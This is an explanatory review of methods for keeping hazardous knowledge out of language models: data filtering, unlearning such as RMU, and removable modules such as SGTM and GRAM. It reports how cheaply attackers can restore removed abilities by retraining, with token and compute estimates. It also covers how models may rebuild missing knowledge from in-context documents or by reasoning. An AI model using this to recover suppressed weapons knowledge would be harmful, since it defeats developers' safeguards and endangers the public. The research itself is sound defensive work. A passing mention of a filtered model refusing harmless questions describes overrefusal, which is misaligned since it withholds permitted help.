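Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the team used the small model instead. They then trained pairs of language models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

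Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

*(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67*

The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose, mathematics or ordinary science. If some of that remaining advantage came from tricks such as picking the longest answer, the filter removed more than a third of the real knowledge. Either way, a drop of three percentage points in a model that barely beat chance is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a strong model.

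The team's most instructive result came from a two-step filter that combined the small model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than the one trained with no filter, even though Sonnet had scored best on the labelled documents. The researchers suspect that the documents Claude had written were too unlike real ones, and that a short set of instructions could not capture what makes a document harmful. They could discover the filter's failure only by training and testing whole models, which becomes very expensive at the scale of a commercial system.

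### Filtering words instead of documents

When a mostly harmless document contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents has to either keep the paragraph or discard the entire document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Models can evidently learn a good deal from small fragments. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, whose developers gave it only English pages but which still picked up some French from phrases quoted in them.

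Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a safe stand-in for removing weapons knowledge while keeping the science around it. They used two methods. In the first, the medical words stay in the training text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces those words.

They found the medical words with an interpretability tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing language model into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They selected 600 features related to medicine and marked a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical word and activated one. The second rule let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". The tool was too slow for the full training set, so they used its labels to train a small,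 fast classifier.

They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. If the filtered model used computation *C* and an unfiltered model would need only *C₀*, then

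*slowdown = C / C₀*

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering.

The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is less precise than it looks because it appears to depend on extending a trend line. In this kind of training, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million parameters. No model in the series is that small. Other tests still support the general finding. The models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

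Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. As models grow, unfiltered ones learn more about the hazardous subject and filtered ones fall further behind them. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but neither study included models with more than 3 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. A strong enough model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself.

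How long a filtered model stays ignorant depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Rathi and Radford counted how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a standard unlearning method, but those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar test on a one-billion-parameter model in *DETER* (2026). After document filtering, about 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Part of this gap probably arises because a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about medicine.

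Glarou and Jaggi also used the documents that the filter removed. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens to restore the model's medical predictions, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That is still not much text, but the advantage over filtering alone grew steadily with model size.

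### What filters get wrong

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the test documents that contained proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. The test set included ordinary web pages, all of which the list had already flagged, so its precision looks worse than it would on a random sample. Still, O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and they expect that many of the deleted documents were harmless.

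The team also trained a model on data filtered by a much less sensitive classifier, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. If this weaker filter was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted at that stage were harmless. Even the weaker filter deleted documents such as a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a set of French translation exercises.

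*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers would normally reject as poor. The study tested filters for quality, not for hazards, but its result suggests that discarding millions of harmless documents may make a large model perform worse, especially when its developer is running short of text.

The weak filter also deleted a study of hepatitis B patients and an article on combining antibiotics. Infectious disease researchers would want a model that can answer questions about both, but they can't get information from a model that never learned it. If a developer uses refusal training instead, it can make exceptions for a hospital or a vaccine company.

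Developers could give such users the knowledge back in two ways, both of which require deciding whom to trust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a database of sensitive papers that a model can consult only when it works for trusted users. This relies on the same weakness that lets attackers supply the missing page. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted users. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing text, which would cost much less than training a second model from scratch.

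Filters also miss some hazardous documents. If a training set contains a million of them and the filter catches 98%, the model still trains on 20,000. Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels and found that even a few made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it deletes more, and large models can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains. But more aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything. Some newer training methods are less affected by mislabeled text.

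Rathi and Radford got their data labels from AI systems far more capable than the models they were training, and they note that such a gap gets harder to find as the trained models grow. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to sort its training data. People can recognize a document about a dangerous subject, but the developer wants to remove the text that produces a dangerous ability, and some of that text may not look dangerous to anyone.

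### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering seems to work best on large bodies of technical knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective for broad domains than for narrow behaviors. For example, removing toxic language from the training data has sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts, found in only a small share of documents, to help with a pathogen, but needs no specific knowledge to be rude or obliging.

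Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed on some niche scientific topics. They also cite a finding that one version of it was ineffective in gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. Hacking knowledge may be especially difficult to filter, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws would be a poor programmer and no use to a security team. Filtering is therefore least useful against cyberattacks, the area where the strongest models have recently advanced the most.

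Even where filtering works, the developer has to teach the model how to respond to questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave fluent but false medical answers, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. When the researchers trained models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical words learned to do so about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

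### The same tools can serve censors

A filter that can remove virology from training data can also remove accounts of a massacre. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that methods for controlling what models say work equally well whatever the purpose, and that governments already use them. They cite reports that Chinese companies remove politically "problematic" material from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, much like the first step in *Deep Ignorance*. The Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. Censorship can also spread without developers intending it. Western models give somewhat censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese because so much of the available Chinese text has already been censored.

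Filtering deserves more of this suspicion than refusals do. If a company trains a model to avoid a subject, users can see it refuse, and a clever prompt may get around that. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the software people use to get past internet censorship. With filtering, users may not realize that anything is missing, and no prompt can recover a fact the model never learned, which would make filtering useful to a dictator for the same reason it is useful against terrorists.

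The best reply is that research on safety filters adds little to a censor's power. Ball and Hackemann rate filtering as the most demanding of the methods they examine, since it requires control of the whole training process and a lot of computing power. A government with that much control over a company can order it to change the model's instructions, which is quick to do, or can ban foreign models, as China has done. Keyword lists are also much older than language models. The reply is weaker for classifiers that recognize viewpoints instead of words, because research does make those more accurate.

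Ball and Hackemann want this research to continue, but with developers opening their methods and data to independent auditors. They also want enough competing models that no single company or state decides what everyone can learn. Openness would also help prevent misuse. If a company listed the subjects it had removed, outsiders could check that the list included nerve agents but not elections, and could tell whether any dangerous subject was missing from it. The exact keywords might help an attacker find hazardous papers, so a company could show those only to auditors.

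### What developers disclose

Developers disclose very little about how they filter training data. Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they checked that the filter had worked. A year later, Casper and colleagues found that the documents companies publish with their models still often omit how much data they filtered.

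The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, lists data filtering under safety. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal information from the training data, and they say that filtering aimed at individual harms will come in future. Nothing in the description suggests that the model knows less about weapons than it otherwise would.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they filter out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. These developers can describe their filters briefly because biologists had already sorted the data by organism.

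A useful disclosure about a general language model would need to include the subjects removed, the share of documents deleted, the filter's error rates on real documents, and a comparison with an unfiltered model. The comparison is the hardest to provide because it requires training a second model. O'Brien and colleagues could afford it because all their pretraining runs together cost less than $500,000, but a company that spends far more on a single model is unlikely to train another just to measure the filter's effect. Without that comparison, a low score on a test of weapons knowledge could mean that the filter worked, that the model would have scored badly anyway, or that the testers did not get its best performance.

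## Erasing hazardous knowledge or confining it to removable parts of a model

A developer that removes an ability from a model needs a way to tell whether it has really gone. Shah and colleagues propose a standard based on cost: restoring the ability should cost about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. If restoring it takes *R* tokens of further training, and teaching it to a model that never had it takes *N* tokens, then

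*restoration ratio = R / N*

A ratio of 1 meets the standard, while a ratio close to 0 means that the model kept most of the ability and the developer only hid it. A model trained on filtered data meets the standard automatically because it never had the ability. The standard is much harder to meet once a model has been trained on the hazardous documents.

Shah and colleagues add that incomplete removal can still be worthwhile. Outsiders can't easily retrain a model whose weights stay on the developer's computers, so even a weak barrier may stop them from accessing the hazardous ability.

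*Position* (2026), which criticizes loose use of the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for methods that produce roughly the model the developer would have had without training on the unwanted documents. The model must therefore also lose anything useful it learned from those documents. Developers, however, usually want a model that knows nothing about weapons but keeps everything useful it learned from the same documents. *Position* accepts that methods with this aim may be valuable but calls them suppression or editing.

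### Unlearning after training

The method that researchers most often use for comparison is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the study that introduced the WMDP questions about weapons. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. RMU trains the model a little more, so that hazardous text pushes one layer's numbers toward a random direction while ordinary text leaves them where they were. Let *h* be the layer's numbers in the new model and *h₀* those in the original, *x_f* a hazardous text and *x_r* an ordinary one, *u* the random direction, and *c* and *α* settings that the developer chooses. The training minimizes

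*‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²*

One unlearning method trains a model with a two-term loss. The first term scrambles the model's representation of hazardous text, and the second penalizes changes to its representations of other text. When a user asks about pathogens, the later layers receive noise and the model answers badly.

Early results looked strong. Li and colleagues first tried a version that pushed the model's internal activity from an expert's toward a novice's. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from a treated model's internal activity did only slightly better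 than guessing, so Li and colleagues concluded that their method did more than hide the knowledge.

A model can store a fact in its weights without the fact showing up in its activity, especially if the developer has just trained it to scramble that activity. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test for facts that remain in the weights in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* In one version, a model unlearns the years of 785 historical events. An attacker retrains it on 628 of them and then asks about the other 157. Nobody can work out the year of one event from the year of an unrelated one, so if the model now answers correctly, the answers must have stayed in its weights after unlearning.

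Deeb and Roger ran the test on historical dates, general academic subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. Whenever a method left the model's other knowledge mostly intact, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Guessing accounts for some of that, since the questions were multiple choice, but if the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would reach only 36% of its score. Even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that it wrecked the rest of the model's knowledge, retraining recovered most of the dates.

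The test works only for separate facts. Nobody can divide the ability to write software into independent pieces, give an attacker some of them and check whether the model recovers the rest. Passing the test would not prove removal either, because unlearning might have hidden each fact in a different way. Deeb and Roger also found that two of the three methods worked much better on facts they had recently taught the model. Studies that teach a model invented facts and then erase them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

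Later studies have found the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter model, which regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cyber questions after modest retraining. With a newer variant, the gain was 30 points. The paper also notes that a model can appear to resist retraining because unlearning damaged it so badly that it hardly works.

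*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites a possible reason for these failures, which is that training after pretraining largely leaves facts stored where pretraining put them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the problem to most methods changing the few directions in which a model's internal activity varies most, because retraining easily reverses those changes. Its own method changes the less prominent directions, and attackers recovered significantly less of the WMDP knowledge. That is progress, but meeting DeepMind's standard would also require a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

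*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes unlearning first and then distilling, which means training a fresh model to imitate the treated model's outputs. The fresh model does not inherit the old weights, so it learns only what appears in those outputs. The experiments also showed that good behavior is weak evidence of removal, because models that had the ability kept a hidden version of it even after being trained to match the outputs of a model without it. Attackers could bring the hidden ability back out. Distillation removed it, but requires training another model.

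### Routing knowledge into parameters that can be deleted

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next word, and a program calculates the gradient, which is the set of changes to the parameters that would improve the prediction. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly, so knowledge of virology ends up spread through the whole network, mixed with grammar and everything else. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which lets a developer control which parts of the network store the knowledge as the model learns it.

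*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced an improved version called Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM. The developer first reserves a small part of every layer for hazardous knowledge. During training on text labelled hazardous, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but the training program updates only the reserved ones. For clearly harmless text, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. For text without a confident label, the program trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they had learned.

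The main advantage of gradient routing over filtering is that it can confine what a model learns from hazardous text that was not labelled. Suppose a classifier misses a virology paper. A model trained on filtered data learns from that paper as it would from any other. With gradient routing, the reserved part already holds much of what the model knows about virology, so most of what the model learns from the paper goes there too. Researchers call this absorption. As evidence of it, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled hazardous text changed the reserved parameters much more than harmless text did.

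They also measured how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the model. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the "hazard", and withheld the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens:

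*leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%*

If a filter missed the same text, leakage would be 100%, because the model would learn from all of it. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But even the largest model is tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than weapons research is from medicine.

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using an imperfect automatic classifier to label the articles. They compared SGTM with a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology. SGTM removed more biology than the filter and kept more of the neighboring subjects, but the model needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

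The attack results are the most relevant to DeepMind's standard. After SGTM, it took 92 million tokens of biology to make the model as good at biology as an unfiltered one, the same as after strict filtering. After RMU, it took 13 million. The restoration ratio in this test was therefore about 1 for SGTM and about 0.14 for RMU.

### One model with several removable modules

SGTM produces two versions of a model, one with the hazardous knowledge and one without. A developer may want more than two, since a vaccine laboratory needs virology but not advanced hacking. Training a separate filtered model for every kind of customer would be extremely expensive.

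*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small module to each layer for every hazardous subject. During training on virology text, the model uses its shared parameters and the virology module, and the module always learns from the text. During training on ordinary text, the program sometimes switches on a random module, so the shared parameters learn to work whether or not a module is active. To remove a subject, the developer deletes its module or leaves it switched off.

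In the main test in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the shared parameters still learned from about half of the batches of hazardous text, although the paper describes them as frozen while the model learns from such text. Roland and colleagues allow this because the shared parameters also gain something useful from the text, but it makes removal of the hazardous knowledge less complete.

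That test used models with 800 million parameters. The team trained them on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens (0.25% of the data) from each of four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Turning the four modules on or off gives 16 possible configurations. The main results average five of them, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Producing those five took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM.

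Roland and colleagues scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.5 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. Switching off a GRAM module lowered the score for the module's subject about as much as filtering did, with little effect on the model's predictions of general text.

The team then acted as attackers and trained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM and filtering held up well, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, lost most of its effect. The same pattern appeared in a smaller experiment on children's stories, where the attack raised the score on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt. The scores start high because predicting a children's story mostly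 takes ordinary English, so even a model trained on no text about aliens does fairly well on a story about them. The attack was small, and Roland and colleagues expect someone with much more text or computing power to recover part of the knowledge from a GRAM model, as with a filtered one.

A simpler method did as well as GRAM in the main comparison. The developer trains a model on filtered data, then uses a common technique called LoRA to add a small set of extra weights for each hazardous subject. GRAM was better at combining subjects. With all four modules on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas a model with all four LoRA add-ons got worse at everything.

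GRAM also did better when labels were missing, as they usually are for a developer with billions of documents. In a test on models with 400 million parameters, the researchers withheld the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as ordinary text, so their models learned the hazardous subjects and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM trained all its modules on that half and relied on absorption. After the researchers deleted the modules, it scored 0.60 on those subjects, and its general performance was only slightly lower than filtering's.

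Labels were missing at random in that test, which probably made absorption easier. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. If it labels nearly all documents about known viruses but none about some new technique, the virology module may learn too little about that technique to absorb the knowledge in the unlabeled documents. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as a subject for future research.

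Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It closely matched filtering at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on removed subjects. This is encouraging, but they caution that larger GRAM models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. This matters because an attacker can use whatever ability the model has, however far it lags behind an unfiltered version.

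Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and says it is "not sure it ever will be". The experiments measured only how well models predict text, and nobody knows how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Roland and colleagues think that training could either strengthen or erode the separation between modules. This uncertainty matters especially for hacking, because models learn much of their programming skill by practising during later training, when there may be no document to label.

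### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A developer can also suppress a hazardous subject during training. DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, does this by periodically training the model against the medical documents that a filter removed. The extra steps increase computation by only about 2%.

One experiment with DETER shows how easily a developer could overestimate such a method. A training program stores running averages of past updates to guide the next ones. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the finished model scored far lower on medicine than when each had its own. But nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of an attack, and the model had also become much worse at biology. A low score before an attack is therefore weak evidence of tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore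 what the developer removed.

With separate averages, even the smallest DETER model (113 million parameters) needed 3 times as much medical text to retrain as a model that had only gone through filtering. Applying RMU to the largest filtered model (about 1 billion parameters) raised the amount needed by only about half.

### What it costs to restore an ability

For the largest DETER model, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The restoration ratio is therefore about 20, well above DeepMind's standard.

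Restoring the ability was nevertheless very cheap. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained the model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion in total, so the attacker needed only a tiny fraction of that:

*2.09 million / 20 billion ≈ 0.01%*

That much text is equivalent to a few hundred research papers. Training on it takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and a single modern AI chip can do that in about a minute. Finding the best settings for the attack would take longer but still require little computation.

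DETER can exceed the standard and still take little training to undo because the standard is relative. A filtered model already understands English and knows a good deal of biology, so it needs very little training to predict medical papers, and 20 times that amount is still small. The attacker's training also did not grow as a share of the original training in larger models. It was about 0.017% for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest, although Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine less strongly in the largest one.

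The table compares these results with those from Wikipedia.

| Model and treatment | Tokens needed to restore the subject | Restoration ratio | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million parameters: RMU | 13 million | 0.14 | 0.35% |
| Biology: strict filtering | 92 million | 1 | 2.5% |
| Biology: SGTM | 92 million | 1 | 2.5% |
| Medicine, 1 billion parameters: filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.0005% |
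| Medicine: filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 0.0007% |
| Medicine: DETER | 2.09 million | 20 | 0.01% |

RMU's ratio is above 1 in the medical experiment only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had already gone through filtering. The ratio is also not very informative by itself. In the table, SGTM has a much lower ratio than DETER, yet restoring its subject took 44 times as much text.

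Much of the difference in how many tokens the attacker needed comes from how the researchers defined success. In the Wikipedia test, the attacker had to match an unfiltered model on the kind of text that model had been trained on. In the DETER test, the unfiltered model had learned medicine mainly from educational web pages, but the researchers scored it on papers from PubMed, a medical research archive. The attacker trained directly on PubMed papers, so its model probably caught up partly by learning their style.

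*Deep Ignorance* reports a much larger figure, 300 million tokens, but it also covered a different subject, used models nearly seven times as large, and tested them on answering questions, which is a harder measure. Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that the choice of measure matters. They continued their attack to 0.08% of pretraining, or about 16 million tokens, and the DETER model was still worse on medical questions than a filtered model given the same training. So the 2.09 million tokens restored the model's ability to predict medical papers, but probably not all the medical knowledge a user would want.

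A developer that publishes a model's weights should therefore report, along with the ratio, how much text and computing power an attacker would need to restore an ability, how hard the text would be to get, and what the model could do afterwards.

### The judgments that modules still require

A developer that uses removable modules doesn't have to judge each request, but it still has to decide which data go into which module. Roland and colleagues could label their data mostly by source, for example by taking virology papers from a biomedical archive. Attacks on computer networks are harder to separate from the defense of those networks, because the same documents, and often the same paragraphs, discuss both. Anthropic considers this an open problem for both filtering and GRAM, since some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

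The developer also has to choose the modules before training starts. If researchers recognize a new danger later, the model will have no module for it. Creating more modules at the start may help. In the experiment with children's stories, GRAM still separated removed topics from retained ones when the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, although removal became somewhat less complete.

Someone then has to decide which users get which modules, and Shah and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, vetted users reach the more capable version through a separate, secure connection, so the developer judges each user once. In the second, everyone can use the full model, but the system checks for permission whenever a user tries to use a dangerous capability. The second gives more people access, but the system has to recognize each attempt, which brings back the difficulty of judging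 individual requests.

Confining hazardous knowledge to removable modules gives no protection if someone steals the complete set of weights, because the thief gets every module. A developer that publishes a model can delete the hazardous modules first, which leaves none to steal from the published copy and no users to vet. But anyone can try to retrain the published model on hazardous text, so the protection lasts only as long as attackers cannot get that text.

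## Whether a strong model can work out what it was never taught

Data filtering, unlearning and removable modules all take knowledge away from a model. A model that reasons well enough may be able to rebuild what is missing, so an attacker would not need to find hazardous text and retrain the model on it. The model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary science left in its training data, or learn it from documents a user supplies. It might also run experiments and learn from the results. A model capable of continual learning (updating its knowledge while in use) could then keep what it had learned.

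Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from harmless documents that a filter has approved. They write that researchers still have no practical theory for predicting which abilities a leading model will gain from its training data.

### Missing facts and missing skills

Some hazards depend on specific facts that somebody had to discover by experiment, such as how a particular microbe responds to heat. Reasoning can narrow down the answer but often can't settle it. Other hazards depend mostly on general skill. Ordinary programming, for example, teaches most of what a hacker needs to break into a program, which is to read the code, notice an assumption the programmer made, and look for an input that violates it.

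It also matters how easily an attacker can check the model's guesses. Suppose a procedure depends on ten missing facts, and each guess the model makes has an independent 50% chance of being right. If the attacker can check every fact separately, they will need about 20 guesses on average. If they can only find out whether the whole procedure works, the average number of attempts is

*1 / 0.5^10 = 1,024*

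A hacker can usually check each step, while someone working with a pathogen may learn only that the whole procedure failed. This is another reason filtering protects better against biological weapons than against hacking. But the protection shrinks quickly as models improve. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, the attacker needs about three attempts at the whole procedure.

This may help explain why Bengio and colleagues found that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Filtering out a whole domain removes thousands of facts and many of the documents from which a model could infer them. But the domain also has to be separable from the subjects the developer wants to keep, and hacking, though broad, overlaps heavily with programming.

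### Facts that the training data only imply

A model can use information from its training that does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, a term that *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces to Berglund and colleagues in 2023. The term first covered recalling separate facts, and researchers later studied whether models could connect them.

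In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could recover knowledge that a developer had censored. In one of their five tasks, they trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various named ones. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Distances from three known cities are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, so the documents together identified the city. No single document did, so a filter that judges each one separately would have kept them all.

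The models did this unreliably, especially smaller ones faced with complex structures. The task was also easier than rebuilding hazardous knowledge, because the models already knew about Paris and only had to connect it with the unnamed city. A model trained on filtered text might have no concept of what it has to infer.

In later experiments, models drew surprisingly broad conclusions from narrow data. Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes studies in which models absorbed more from sources that other training data confirmed than from sources it contradicted. Planting false biology in the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues tried, may therefore be less useful, because a model that has learned enough true biology could learn less from the false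 material.

### Working out an answer or remembering it

A model can appear to derive something that it actually remembers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted equations that Lorentz had explained with an invisible medium called the aether. With the original names, it was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics, it was right in 48%, about the rate expected from guessing. It still identified relativity every time, because the formula is recognizable even with different symbols.

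The model is small by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what the strongest models can derive. The result is more useful as a warning that testers could easily mistake memory for reasoning.

Models trained only on old text allow a cleaner test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested a series of such models on writing Python, a language invented some 60 years later, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than ones trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. But scores rose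 slowly and steadily as the models grew, and even the largest was far weaker than current commercial systems.

The filter for later text also missed some of it, so the 13-billion-parameter model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A careless tester might have mistaken this for foresight. A developer whose filtered model answers a hazardous question has the same difficulty telling whether the filter missed a document or the model worked out the answer. A better filter could fix the first problem but might not prevent the second.

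### Learning from documents in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could find one answer in an abstract, but mastering a whole subject from documents is much harder, and leading models were still not very good at it in early 2026. *CL-bench* (February 2026), a test of learning from supplied material, found that they often neglected or misapplied new information, especially when a task required deeper reasoning. *CL-bench Life* (April 2026) found similar weaknesses with messier material from everyday life. Models including GPT-5.4 tended to rely on surface cues and miss relationships that the documents did not state.

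*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examined why. The models saw a sequence of words produced by a random walk through a hidden layout, such as a line, and then had to do a task that depended on the layout. Leading reasoning models did better than open-weight ones but did not completely solve the task. Most models did reasonably well when the researchers described the layout directly. A textbook that explains how a subject fits together may therefore help a filtered model much more than a collection of research papers. All three tests predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do considerably better.

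Human experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would make a model less useful to an attacker even when the model has a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this on large models. A good test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search engine and compare them on a long, realistic task.

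### Learning by experiment

An attacker rarely needs a model to make an original discovery. Other people have already made the discoveries that a filter removes, and the attacker can tell the model what to look for. This makes it less relevant that some researchers doubt language models can make real discoveries. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), for example, asks whether generalizing from examples and applying known rules could ever lead to a step like Max Planck's. Planck explained the radiation of hot objects by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts, an idea with no place in the physics of the time.

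*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) raises a more practical difficulty. It uses the Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to judge how much a sample has missed. If a sample contains *n* statements, and *n₁* of them appear exactly once, then

*chance that the next statement is new ≈ n₁ / n*

A model's discoveries and the falsehoods it makes up are both statements it did not see in training, and even its plausible conjectures include some of each. A model that proposes new ideas therefore needs some way to test them, such as a proof checker or a laboratory.

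In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested how well models learn from experiments. They built five simulated worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules unlike those on Earth, so a model could not rely on what it had read. A system built around the model proposed hypotheses, chose experiments and ran them on simulated instruments for up to 24 hours.

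In the best of three runs in each world, GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

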